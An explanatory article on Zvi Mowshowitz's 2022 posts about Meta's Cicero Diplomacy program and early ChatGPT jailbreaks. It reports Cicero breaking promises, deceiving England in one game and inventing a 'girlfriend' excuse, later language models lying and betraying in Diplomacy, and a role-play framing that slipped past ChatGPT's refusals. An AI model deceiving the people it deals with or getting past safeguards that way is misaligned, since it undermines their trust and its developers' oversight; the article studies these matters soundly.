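# Zvi Mowshowitz's 2022 posts on Meta's Cicero and the ChatGPT jailbreaks

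## What were the two posts about?

The American writer Zvi Mowshowitz published the blog posts "On the Diplomacy AI" and "Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day" on 28 November and 2 December 2022. The first assesses Cicero, a program from Meta that had just reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game of conquest in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. The second collects users' tricks for getting ChatGPT, OpenAI's new chatbot, to answer requests that OpenAI had trained it to refuse.

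Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which in 2022 was best known for its regular posts on Covid. Both posts came before the numbered weekly AI series he started in February 2023.

Mowshowitz thought Cicero handled the basics of Diplomacy but had not solved the game. He attributed much of its success to the conditions of play: very short turns, anonymous players, and one-off games in which nobody could learn its habits and exploit them. He also thought poorly of its strategy. One of Cicero's authors, a strong tournament player, disputed that judgement in the comments, and Mowshowitz amended the post to record the objections and point readers to them. On balance, he wrote, the news had not changed his view of AI much in any direction.

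The ChatGPT post is mostly a string of examples from a couple of days, with only a few lines of argument. Mowshowitz argued that if a model has a capability, users will find a way to get at it, and no amount of tuning the model's output will remove that capability. The examples are thin evidence for such a broad conclusion.

Both arguments concern how people adapt to an AI system. Cicero did well among people who had no chance to adapt to it, while ChatGPT's refusals failed as soon as many people tried to get around them.

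### How Diplomacy works

The game starts in 1901 on a map of Europe, and each player runs one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Some territories are supply centres, and the number a power holds determines how many armies and fleets it can keep. A player who holds a majority of the centres, 18 out of 34, wins outright. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the 2022 *Science* paper by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues that introduced Cicero, describes two other endings: the surviving players agree to a draw, or the game reaches a turn limit and the number of centres each player holds decides the scores.

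*Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, points out that Diplomacy has no dice or other source of chance. The uncertainty comes from the other players. Everyone secretly writes one order for each unit, and all the orders take effect at once.

The talking matters because of a rule called support. All units are equally strong, so two that try to enter the same territory block each other. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, an account of separate work on the game at DeepMind, explain that a unit with another unit's support gets in. Suppose Italy has a unit in Greece and wants Bulgaria, which a Turkish unit occupies. Alone, Italy fails, one against one. If Austria orders its own unit in Serbia to support the attack, it becomes two against one and the Turkish unit has to leave. The supporting unit can belong to any player,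 and a power with three or four units will not get far without support from other players.

Players therefore trade favours of this kind in private, one-to-one conversations before each set of moves. Their agreements are not binding. Meta AI, the company's research division, writes in a guide to the game that players can misrepresent their plans and double-deal. Austria may promise the support from Serbia and then use the unit to move into Greece as soon as Italy has left it. Players use the word "stab" for an attack on someone who had reason to expect cooperation.

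Players can talk freely in full-press Diplomacy, while in no-press Diplomacy they cannot exchange messages and have to infer one another's intentions from the board.

### A planner and a language model

Meta AI (2022) announced Cicero on 22 November 2022 and presented it as a step beyond earlier game-playing programs such as Deep Blue in chess and AlphaGo in Go. Chess and Go are purely adversarial, and players gain nothing by talking. They also suit a training method called self-play, in which a program improves by playing huge numbers of games against itself. In a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play methods will in principle find a strategy that nobody can beat on average.

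That guarantee no longer holds once players need to cooperate. Copies of a program can settle on conventions that work among themselves but make no sense to a person. Bakhtin and colleagues had run into this problem before, even without dialogue. An earlier self-play program of theirs was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several humans because it had not learned what human allies expect.

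They split the work between a planning system, which picks the moves, and a language model, which writes messages that fit them. Both rely heavily on records of human play. The team obtained 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy.net, of which 40,408 included conversation, with almost 13 million messages in all.

The planner starts from imitation. A model trained on the human games looks at the board and the conversation so far and estimates how likely a person in each position would be to make each possible move. Used alone this is brittle, since the model can pick up accidental correlations between what people wrote and what they did. So the planner corrects it. It treats each player as someone who wants to do well but who also stays fairly close to what a human would normally do, and it gives each player *i* a modified score to maximise:

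U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here π_i is the player's policy, a set of probabilities over possible moves, and π_−i is everyone else's policies. The first term, u_i, is how well the player can expect to do. In the second, τ_i is the human-like policy from the imitation model, and D_KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. As λ increases, the planner's predictions shift from whatever is best for each player towards how people usually play. The planner works towards a solution by repeatedly adjusting each player's predicted policy in light of the others'.

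Cicero then chooses its own move as the best reply to those predictions. It still favors human-like moves, but the team set the weight on that preference, λ, to just 0.003, so Cicero can depart from typical human play when the typical move is a poor one.

Calculating u_i requires an estimate of how good any given position is. The team did use self-play for this, with a similar penalty for drifting away from human behaviour. They did not simulate conversations during this training, which would have taken an extreme amount of computation. The planner could still learn the effects of talking from the moves in the human games, because players who had struck a deal made coordinated moves.

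Conversation gets into the plan through the imitation model, and the paper contains a good illustration. Cicero is playing France, is stuck in a fight with England, and has just proposed calling it off. The researchers tried out three replies:

- England agrees to withdraw if Cicero's fleet pulls back. The planner now puts the chance of an English retreat at 85%, withdraws the fleet and starts moving armies away from the coast.
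- England answers that it cannot trust France. The planner puts the chance of an attack at about 90%, keeps the armies where they are and sends the fleet against Edinburgh.
- England agrees, but only if Cicero also moves its units out of Kiel and Holland. The planner rejects that part as too dangerous, pulls the fleet back anyway and leaves the armies on the coast to defend.

The third case shows that a friendly message does not simply overwrite Cicero's plan. The planner weighs what people tend to do after such a conversation against what they could gain by doing something else. It has no separate component for detecting lies in incoming messages.

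Cicero's planner is linked to its language model by an "intent", which is a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is addressing. The team made Cicero's half the move it currently plans to make, partly for the sake of honesty. For the other half, the program selects the move that would help Cicero most from those the recipient seems reasonably likely to make. The language model then turns the pair into a message. In one of the paper's examples, Cicero, playing Austria, has asked Italy for help in reaching Bohemia. Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return, and Cicero replies that it has ordered its unit in Serbia to provide it.

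To teach the model this skill, the researchers used software to label each human message in the training data with the moves it appeared to be about. The model learned to write the message from those moves, and during a game the planner supplied the moves. This spared the language model most of the work of judging which moves were legal or wise. That helped because the model was small even for 2022. It had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020.

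The division of labour made a measurable difference. Diplomacy experts rated messages written for 126 game situations by three versions of the model: one that saw only the conversation, one that also saw the state of the game, and the full version, which was also given intents.

| What the model was given | Consistent with the game state | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
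| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and game state | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, game state and intents | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Giving the model the board state did most to stop it from writing about positions that did not exist, while giving it the intents did more to keep its messages consistent with the plan. About one message in eight still contradicted the game state, but these ratings are for messages that had not yet gone through the last stage, a series of filters that removed bad candidates. An ensemble of 16 classifiers caught 83% of nonsense messages in a small test. Other filters removed messages that contradicted the intent or would have harmed Cicero's position by revealing too much.

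Cicero repeated the whole cycle every time it sent or received a message. When the negotiating period ended, it played the last move it had computed.

### Forty games in an online league

Meta's team entered Cicero in a league on webDiplomacy.net, where it played 40 games between 19 August and 13 October 2022. The games were "blitz" Diplomacy, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, so each ended within two hours. Cicero sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play, or about 130 per game.

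Its mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. An equal share among seven players would be about 14.3%, so Cicero took a little under twice its share. (The two averages fit together as they should: 25.8 plus six times 12.4 comes to roughly 100.)

Cicero's headline result was a finish in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, but that group includes people with only two or three games, whose averages mean little. Its second place among the 19 participants with five or more games is more telling, though 19 is not a large field. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league, against a field of 21 that included only six participants with at least five games. The organisers ranked people by their best three results out of a maximum of six, which favours anyone who plays often.

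The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing in Communications of the ACM, described Cicero's opponents as a mix of professionals and amateurs. They called the results impressive but judged that Cicero was not yet at or near world-champion level. "Human-level" in the paper's title therefore means better than most players in a fast online league.

Nobody told the human players that they were facing an AI in these games, although the website tells users that it has taken part in AI research and that some game modes include AI players. The league also hid usernames during play. The team revealed Cicero's identity to all the players after the research ended. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, no message sent during a game suggested that a player had noticed. One player voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts in a post-game chat, but this did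 not expose Cicero. The researchers think Cicero went undetected partly because of time pressure and because humans sometimes make similar mistakes.

### ChatGPT and the first jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two days after Mowshowitz's post on Cicero, as a free research preview open to anyone who signed up. In *A new AI game*, published on 4 December, Willison (2022) called it by far the most accessible tool of its kind he had seen. Meta had tested Cicero on 82 opponents who didn't suspect they were playing a machine. OpenAI had in effect invited anyone online to test ChatGPT, and its users knew what they were talking to.

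After its initial training, a language model only continues text, including text that most companies would not want their product to write. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn such a model into an assistant. In RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns from their choices to predict which answers they will prefer, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly.

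This kind of training also produces refusals. When someone asked for help with a crime, ChatGPT would usually say it could not assist. Such a refusal is one example of a safeguard, which is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers can train safeguards into the model or place them around it, such as a separate filter that checks the output.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2023) quotes an account of how OpenAI built ChatGPT that uses the word similarly, to describe users tricking the chatbot into behaving badly. A jailbreak usually relies on wording and takes no technical skill. For instance, people found on release day that ChatGPT might refuse a direct request and then supply the same material as lines for an actor playing a part. OpenAI had warned that the model would sometimes respond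 to harmful instructions.

Several such methods were circulating by the end of the first day, mostly as screenshots on Twitter. Mowshowitz could not find a collection of them, so he compiled one himself.

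## Why did Cicero beat most of its human opponents?

In "On the Diplomacy AI", Mowshowitz argued that the conditions of play suited a machine and that Cicero gained a further advantage by being able to write so much. Later evidence mostly contradicts his low opinion of Cicero's moves and is mixed on his other claims.

### The format

In a five-minute turn, a person has to study the board, work out orders and hold up to six conversations, while a computer can do a lot in that time. Mowshowitz expected longer turns to favour the humans and doubted Cicero would do well at a world championship with full-length negotiation.

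A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post suggested another reason for Meta to prefer short games: chatbots at the time tended to lose track of long conversations. Cicero's design makes this plausible. Brown, Dinan and colleagues report in the paper's supplement, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), that the language model could take in at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, including both the state of the game and the conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues also mention that the model copied the style of its own earlier messages, so one short or incoherent message made more of them likely.

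Mowshowitz thought anonymity also helped Cicero, because it had learned from a huge record of human play while the humans had never had a chance to study it. In Meta's earlier experiments with no-press Diplomacy, several players said they had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it, though they often failed. Meta's team expected something similar if they announced Cicero's presence, which was one reason they didn't.

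The league's games stopped at the end of 1908, after eight game years. Mowshowitz thought people were slow to plan for this and kept worrying about years that would never be played. In a demonstration video, the human player only began to play for the finish in 1907. Noam Brown, who helped build Cicero, replied in the comments that the early finish had hurt the program, since it handled endgames well and would have gained from a later date such as 1910. Mowshowitz answered that he had meant that a known end date changes how people should play the years before it. A LessWrong commenter doubted that Cicero had adjusted to the end date, and pointed to two bots in the video that passed up centres on the last move.

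The league used a sum-of-squares scoring system, which makes each player's share of the points proportional to the square of the number of centres they hold. Mowshowitz mistakenly wrote that it used rank scoring, in which the order of finish decides the points. His conclusion that players benefit from attacking the leader still holds, but less strongly. Suppose one player has been eliminated and the others hold 10, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2 centres. The player with six has 36 of 238 points, or 15.1%. Taking a centre from the leader raises that to 21.1%, and taking one from the player with three raises it to 19.9%.

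### Talking to everyone at once

Mowshowitz thought the core skill of online Diplomacy was talking a lot. Each player has limited time for six opponents, so a long message shows the recipient that the sender expects to keep working with them. People also tend to go quiet with someone they are about to attack. Experienced players know this, and Mowshowitz advised treating a sudden drop in messages as a sign of a coming betrayal. Cicero could write detailed messages to all six opponents for the whole game, including those it was about to attack.

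In the demonstration video, however, Cicero played Austria and failed to answer the human player, Russia, during one turn. The human took the silence as a warning and moved into Galicia, which the two had agreed to leave empty. The war that followed nearly eliminated him. Mowshowitz thought the silence was a bug, since Cicero had no reason to stop sending messages, whatever it was planning.

To improve the messages, Meta's team also labelled the training games with player ratings and had the model write like a player in roughly the top fifth. For the first message of a game, when there was no conversation to build on, they gave it examples written by Diplomacy experts. Raters compared 121 pairs of messages and preferred the ones written with this help 73% of the time.

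Some evidence from human games suggests that talkative players do better. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label messages from webDiplomacy games with eight kinds of negotiation, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight correlated with gaining more centres that year, and discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24. Eventual winners also negotiated more than losers who held the same number of centres. These correlations are fairly weak and don't show that negotiating causes success, since a player with good prospects may have more to talk about. All eight kinds also correlated closely with the number of sentences, which makes it hard to tell good technique from volume.

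### Were its moves any good?

Mowshowitz called the planner "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy". He based this on the demonstration video of a single game between one human and six copies of Cicero. If he was right, the format and Cicero's negotiating made up for its weak play.

Brown objected to this more than to anything else in the post. He wrote that expert players generally thought Cicero's tactics and strategy were extremely strong, perhaps expert level, and saw more room for improvement in its dialogue. He said he had come third in that year's North American championship, which matches the results Hood (2022) gives in *Tanya Gill Takes Dipcon*. Mowshowitz replied that he had played only one tournament game of Diplomacy, along with many games against simple bots and non-experts.

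Mowshowitz and Brown argued at length about Cicero's moves as France in spring 1904, when it sent a fleet to the Irish Sea and kept fighting for Belgium. Mowshowitz thought the fight for Belgium was silly and that France should have shipped an army from Picardy to London or Wales that same turn. Brown answered that France needed three armies at home against a hostile Germany, and that the fleet could carry an army to Liverpool a turn later, when England would have no army there to stop it. Mowshowitz replied with a detailed line of play that he thought almost guaranteed London.

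Brown then consulted a Diplomacy expert, who preferred Belgium because it would take centres from France's main competitor, but would play it only some of the time. Landing in Wales was also reasonable, but it did not guarantee London, since Germany could support an English unit there. Both Cicero's move and Mowshowitz's alternative were therefore defensible, so the move is poor evidence that Cicero played badly.

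Brown asked for a correction, or at least a note pointing readers to his comments. Mowshowitz added the note and amended the post in several places to record the objections. The LessWrong copy still has the original wording, that the planner "is" mediocre. One commenter there quotes a softer version, presumably from the amended post, in which it "seemed to me to be" mediocre.

Stronger evidence comes from no-press Diplomacy, where a program cannot win by talking. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy* (Gray, Lerer et al., 2020) described an agent that ranked in the top 2% of human players in anonymous games. A later Meta program, Diplodocus, came first in a 200-game no-press tournament in January 2022. The players knew that each game included a bot, and the games had no fixed end date. Brown conceded that no-press skill carries over only partly to games with conversation, but Cicero's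 planner came from the same line of work. A LessWrong commenter said that the player in the demonstration video had elsewhere called an earlier Meta bot "exceptionally strong tactically".

The video also showed Cicero in an unusual setting. Brown explained on LessWrong that Meta had made the video as a demonstration, and that the team had designed Cicero for anonymous games in which players could not tell who was a bot. The human in the video knew that all six opponents were Cicero and adjusted his play accordingly.

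Mowshowitz offered to settle the question by playing no-press games against Meta's bots and publishing the moves. Brown pointed him to a Meta bot for two-player games on webDiplomacy. Mowshowitz then played a few in-game years on the site and said he saw many of the same patterns. However, he was probably facing an older program from the research institute Mila, since the site used that bot for the standard seven-player game.

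### A test with players who knew

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran an approximate test of both men's claims in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They recruited people from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them beforehand that they would face a bot. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in Meta's league, and games typically ended after 14 rounds of moves. Each game had two to four humans, with Cicero in the remaining seats. The 24 games had 69 human seats, some filled by returning players, and 99 Cicero seats.

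Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, clearly more than the 14 or so it would have won if everyone had played equally well. That baseline is high because it held about four of the seven seats in an average game. Cicero also finished with more centres on average than the humans in all seven positions. The gap was very large for Austria (7.9 centres against 1.0) and Turkey (6.9 against 1.1) but tiny for Italy (4.1 against 3.9). Some of the human averages come from very few games, with only five for England.

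To find out how much the messages mattered, the researchers also had Cicero play 180 games against itself, with three of the seven copies able to talk and the other four silent. The talkers used full natural language in one set of games, sent only messages about moves in another, and sent random messages from old games in a third. Talkers who sent messages about moves did best, gaining about 0.2 more supply centres than those who sent random messages (with an uncertainty range of −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 more centres.

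This is good evidence that Cicero does not need conversation to play well against other Ciceros. It is much weaker evidence about Mowshowitz's theory, which concerned how people respond to long and friendly messages. The games with humans are more relevant to that theory. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat in those games and the humans about 107, so it did talk a lot more, as he had said.

Cicero talked more than the humans but was not more convincing. The researchers asked each human to enter their planned moves before negotiations began, and took Cicero's plans from its records. They counted a player as persuaded if the player's final orders included a suggested move that was not in the original plan. Humans and Cicero both tried to persuade in around 8% of their messages, but humans succeeded about twice as often as Cicero at persuading other humans. The researchers also looked for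 broken commitments, where a player told someone they would make a move and then didn't.

| Sender and recipient | Successful persuasion attempts | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

The second column is not very reliable, because software detected the broken commitments and only about half of those it flagged were real when checked against expert judgement. The software also looked only at specific moves, so it missed any player who promised an alliance without meaning it.

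The humans nevertheless thought Cicero was less honest than other humans, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, against 7.1% of messages from other humans. They were bad at spotting lies, and correctly identified only five of those that humans told one another. They also admitted to lying more to Cicero, labelling 273 of their own messages to it as lies, compared with 45 of those to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all the messages humans sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. Dividing each number by the messages humans sent to that kind of recipient gives a smaller gap, of roughly 5% to 2%.

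Players got better at identifying Cicero as a game went on. The researchers measured this with an F-score, which combines the share of a player's accusations that were correct with the share of bots the player found. It runs from 0 to 1, and the average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. The final figure is less impressive than it looks, because in a game with four Ciceros, a player who called all six opponents bots would score 0.8 on the usual calculation. Better evidence is that people who had met Cicero before were more accurate than first-timers, who reached 0.77.

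The evidence counts against Mowshowitz's verdict on Cicero's moves. Cicero kept winning when turns were longer and its opponents expected a bot, even though it persuaded them less often than other humans did. Its planning is therefore the most likely explanation. Wongkamjan and colleagues call its strategy superhuman. The results do fit Mowshowitz's view that Cicero passed as human because people were not looking for a bot.

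Mowshowitz's claim that Cicero owed its success largely to the format is harder to judge. Ten minutes is still very short for Diplomacy, and nobody has tested Cicero in the slow championship games he had in mind. He also said Cicero's success depended on bots being in the minority. In these games bots usually outnumbered the humans, so each person had fewer human allies to win over and often negotiated with several copies of the same program. A cleaner test would put one Cicero, openly labelled, among six experienced human players.

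### Scale or design?

Cicero also became evidence in an older argument about how AI improves. The writer Gwern Branwen is a prominent supporter of the scaling hypothesis, the idea that neural networks will gain new abilities mostly by getting larger and training on more data with more computing power. Gwern recalled that in June 2020 the best networks could not beat humans even at Diplomacy without conversation. Gwern argued that the scaling hypothesis nevertheless implied that AI would master the game, which the researchers working on it had not predicted.

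Marcus and Davis drew nearly the opposite lesson. They described Cicero as a set of hand-designed modules that relied on specially made training data, including thousands of expert judgements of messages and separate sets of examples to stop it miscounting units and misreading negation. To handle a new map or a changed rule, it would probably need retraining almost from scratch on a new collection of human games. They concluded that machine learning may be most valuable inside a highly structured system.

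Mowshowitz leaned towards Marcus and Davis because he thought how Meta had built Cicero mattered more than who had predicted success and when. He admitted he had made no prediction himself. He also agreed with Gwern that the main news was that Meta had bothered to build a Diplomacy AI, and suspected that earlier programs had struggled partly because nobody had tried very hard.

Cicero had a small language model, and its planner handled most of the strategy. Its success showed that careful design was enough to beat most human opponents, but did not settle whether scale would also have been enough. One commenter on *Meta AI announces Cicero*, a 2022 LessWrong discussion, expected someone to succeed within a year or two using a more general model without the special machinery.

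By 2025 general-purpose models could at least play the full game. In June of that year the media company Every launched *AI Diplomacy*, a public contest among 18 models, and reported that the most successful ones learned to lie and betray. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled comparison. Each model received a written description of the board and a list of legal moves, with no training on Diplomacy, and played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model.

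Larger models generally did better, as Gwern's side would expect. But the models made many basic mistakes, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders as invalid. Their play also depended heavily on the instructions. Smaller models kept their units still for many turns until the researchers rewrote the prompt and demanded attacks. With the new prompt, Devstral-Small won nine games in ten as France, up from three. Duffy and colleagues had also written software that worked out routes and nearby threats for each unit, so the system still included a fair amount of human design.

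Conversation did not always help the stronger player. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2, a Chinese model, by 3.1 points on the researchers' scale when nobody could talk, and by a statistically insignificant 0.65 when everyone could. The researchers suspect that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take their territory. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o judged whether four models kept their promises. By its count, they broke between 35% and 51%, most often promises to support another player's units or join an attack.

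The results show that a general model can now play a complete game without a purpose-built planner, which counts against the strongest reading of Marcus and Davis. None of the models tested faced Cicero or a human player, so the results do not show that such a model can match Cicero. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

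## Was Cicero honest, and could opponents exploit it?

Mowshowitz noted that Meta had built Cicero not to deliberately mislead people, although it would readily go back on its word. He thought this was closer to good play than most Diplomacy players realise. He also thought that opponents who knew this could exploit it by asking Cicero for its plans every turn, or by betraying it and trusting that it would not take revenge.

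### How Meta trained Cicero to be honest

Cicero's language model learned from human players how to negotiate, and human players sometimes lie. If players promise to stay out of Belgium and then attack it, a model that learns to connect messages with moves could learn that such a promise is what people write before an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues tried to prevent this when they built the software that labelled each training message with the moves it was about.

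Meta's team had no record of who had lied, so they used a version of the language model to estimate how likely someone was to start the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". They discarded the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained the labelling software on the rest. Before the software labelled a message, they added an invented ending to the conversation, in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders. This pushed the software towards the moves the players had discussed, even if the sender went on to do something else. In a small test, the labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

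The language model therefore learned to write "I'll stay out of Belgium" when the intent was to stay out of Belgium. Cicero's half of the intent was always its current plan, so the message should have been true when Cicero wrote it.

Cicero's messages did not always match its intent, so one filter compared how likely its planned move looked before and after a proposed message. The filter dropped any message that made the move look clearly less likely. Among 1,013 messages from games that an early version played against people, annotators found 20 that contradicted the intent. The filter caught 65% of those and also dropped 24% of the other messages.

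Another filter dealt with the opposite problem, that honesty can give too much away. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where nobody should announce that they are about to play rock. Cicero drafted eight messages and estimated how the recipient would react to each and how well its planned move would then turn out. If the choice of message made enough of a difference, it discarded the worst three and picked one of the others at random. The team set the threshold so that this happened about 15% of the time. A separate model, trained on when people choose to write, helped decide whether Cicero should send a message at all.

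Cicero could therefore hide an attack without lying about it. This makes Mowshowitz's idea of asking for its plans every turn less promising, although an evasive answer or sudden silence would be a clue.

### How a sincere promise could fail

Suppose Cicero is playing Austria and tells Italy that the Austrian unit in Serbia will support an Italian attack, which is what it plans to do. Russia then makes a better offer. Cicero replans after every message, so it finds a better use for the unit and plays the new move when time runs out. Nothing in its design requires it to warn Italy. A LessWrong commenter found a similar case in the demonstration video, where Cicero promised to leave Galicia empty and moved an army there less than a minute later in the footage.

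The planner does give some weight to what Cicero has said. It chooses the move a_i with the highest value of

u_i(a_i, π_−i) + λ log τ_i(a_i)

The first term is Cicero's expected score from the move, given its predictions of what everyone else will do. In the second term, τ_i is the probability that a human in its position would make that move after the same conversation. People often do what they said they would, so a promised move tends to get a higher τ_i and a small bonus.

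With λ at 0.003, the bonus is very small. If a human would make the promised move 50% of the time and a particular treacherous one 1% of the time, the logarithms of those probabilities differ by about 3.9, and multiplying by 0.003 gives roughly 0.012. Cicero would break the promise if doing so raised its expected share of the points by more than 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average player's share of about 14%. A promise therefore mainly affects Cicero's choice between moves that are almost equally good.

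Two other features could make a promise unreliable. First, the team ran each of Cicero's conversations on a separate machine to keep up with five-minute turns, and only a message from the player in that conversation could interrupt it, so a message to England might rest on a plan that a message from Germany had just overturned. Second, the planner worked out moves only for the current turn. For later turns, the intent contained moves from a model that imitated people, so an offer of a long alliance had no long-term plan behind it.

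### The promise to England and the girlfriend

Mike Lewis, a member of the Cicero team, said they had designed it never to backstab intentionally. All its messages matched its plans at the time, he said, but those plans sometimes changed. The paper described Cicero's dialogue as largely honest and helpful, and Meta AI's page about Cicero presented honesty as part of its strength as a player.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined records of Cicero's games and called it "an expert liar". In their strongest example, Cicero played France and finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded it. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because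 Cicero had planned the betrayal with Germany before it made the promise.

The order of the messages rules out the simplest explanation, that Cicero made a sincere promise and later found a better plan, but it doesn't show that Cicero planned the lie. The planner may have briefly dropped the attack and then returned to it, or the machine writing to England may have been using an out-of-date plan. The language model may also have written something that contradicted its intent and got past the filter. Bakhtin and colleagues warned that the model could have trouble with hostile plans, because people rarely tell a victim about a coming attack, so it had few examples to learn from. The promise also depended on what someone else did, and an intent is just a list of moves, which can't express a condition.

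The messages alone aren't enough to determine which of these happened. A record of Cicero's intents at the time would be much better evidence. The disagreement is also partly about the word "deception", which Park and colleagues define as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than telling the truth. Their definition doesn't require a system to have beliefs or goals of its own, so a pattern of messages like the one to England could meet it whatever the cause. But they also call this case premeditated, which is a claim about what Cicero was planning.

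Replanning explains their other broken agreements more easily. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of units and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, broke a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia. When the human asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to stab it. That may not have been the real reason, because intents contain moves but not reasons. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limited Cicero's ability to explain its actions.

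In the strangest example, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes, and when it returned, a player asked where it had been. Cicero answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This had nothing to do with replanning. The model had learned from players who chatted about their lives, and Meta's team knew that it made up personal details. They had blocked about 100 words and phrases that tended to appear in such inventions, including "timezone" and "internet", but this answer got through. It helped Cicero seem human, which the team wanted, since one aim of the experiment was to see whether Cicero could pass as a person.

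Park and colleagues say they found numerous examples of deception but don't give a rate, so we can't tell from their cases whether Cicero was less honest than the people it played. In a rough count by Wongkamjan and colleagues, Cicero broke commitments less often than humans did.

Adam Lerer, another member of Meta's team, said they had abandoned deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt its chances of cooperating later. Bakhtin and colleagues also write that Cicero considered only how conversations would affect the current turn's moves, and did not model how they might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Making the messages honest prevented some short-sighted lies, but it did not stop Cicero from breaking a promise for a short-term gain.

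Gwern raised a subtler possibility, that Cicero could be deceptive as a whole even if its parts were honest. It might favour sincere promises that tend to lead to positions where betrayal is advantageous. The design leaves some room for this, because the planner rates positions by expected final score, including any gains from later attacks, and one of the filters favours messages that get a useful reaction. However, the team left conversation out of the self-play training, so Cicero never practised making promises and benefiting from them later. That makes it less likely that it learned to do so systematically.

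### Does deception in a board game matter?

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about how worrying this was. One called Cicero the most depressing AI news they could remember, mostly because Meta seemed proud of a program that cooperated to form alliances and destroy its enemies. Another compared it to a computer player in the strategy game *Civilization* that signs a peace treaty and then attacks on the roll of a die. They thought this was so far from real life that calling it deception made little sense, and that an AI would need far more general social reasoning than Cicero had to deceive people in the real world.

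Gwern compared the project to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Gwern saw few useful applications for a Diplomacy AI but added that the project was far from the most harmful research in the field.

Mowshowitz wrote that the project should make people see Meta as even more of a bad actor, but gave little argument for this. One reader objected that Meta had been working on Diplomacy publicly for over a year, so Cicero revealed nothing new about the company's plans. The paper's section on manipulation mentions fraud as a possible misuse and recommends more research before anyone uses the technology in the real world.

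Later evidence supports the readers who thought Cicero itself mattered little. General-purpose models later broke many of their promises too, so treacherous play didn't require a specialised program. The case against Meta's publicity is stronger, because its promotional video suggested that Cicero was fundamentally honest when the program would drop a promise for a slightly better move.

### Why Cicero could skip revenge

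Mowshowitz thought the central question in Diplomacy was how to respond to a stab, or betrayal by an ally. Some players let it go, and others spend the rest of the game making sure the attacker loses. Players hesitate to attack because they don't know how far the victim will go.

Cicero seemed to retaliate much less. In the demonstration video, Mowshowitz saw the bots sometimes threaten to give their own centres to another player as punishment, but he thought these threats were mostly empty. Another viewer on LessWrong had the same impression and believed the human won by exploiting the lack of retaliation. One game is weak evidence, but Cicero's design makes the claim plausible. Its planner looked for the best move from the current position, with only a slight preference for moves a human would make. It might well attack a player who had just betrayed it, but only if that was a good move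 anyway.

Mowshowitz connected this to causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act that will cause the best results from now on. Suppose a player threatens to ruin anyone who attacks, and someone attacks anyway. Carrying out the threat would hurt the player and would not undo the attack, so a player following the rule would not retaliate. An opponent who knows the player follows this rule can ignore the threat from the start.

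The rule can still recommend revenge if it would discourage future attacks, as it may for a player who will meet the same people again and has a reputation to protect. *One-Shot vs. Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a discussion on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, points out that shaming and ostracism depend on the offender coming back, and that anonymity lets people act as if they won't. In Meta's league, players couldn't carry a grudge against Cicero from one game to the next, or learn that it didn't hold grudges.

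Cicero's opponents thought they were facing six people, any of whom might take revenge, so they had reason to be careful with all of them. This gave Cicero the benefits of a reputation for revenge without having to use its units to punish anyone. Mowshowitz described the bots as free riders.

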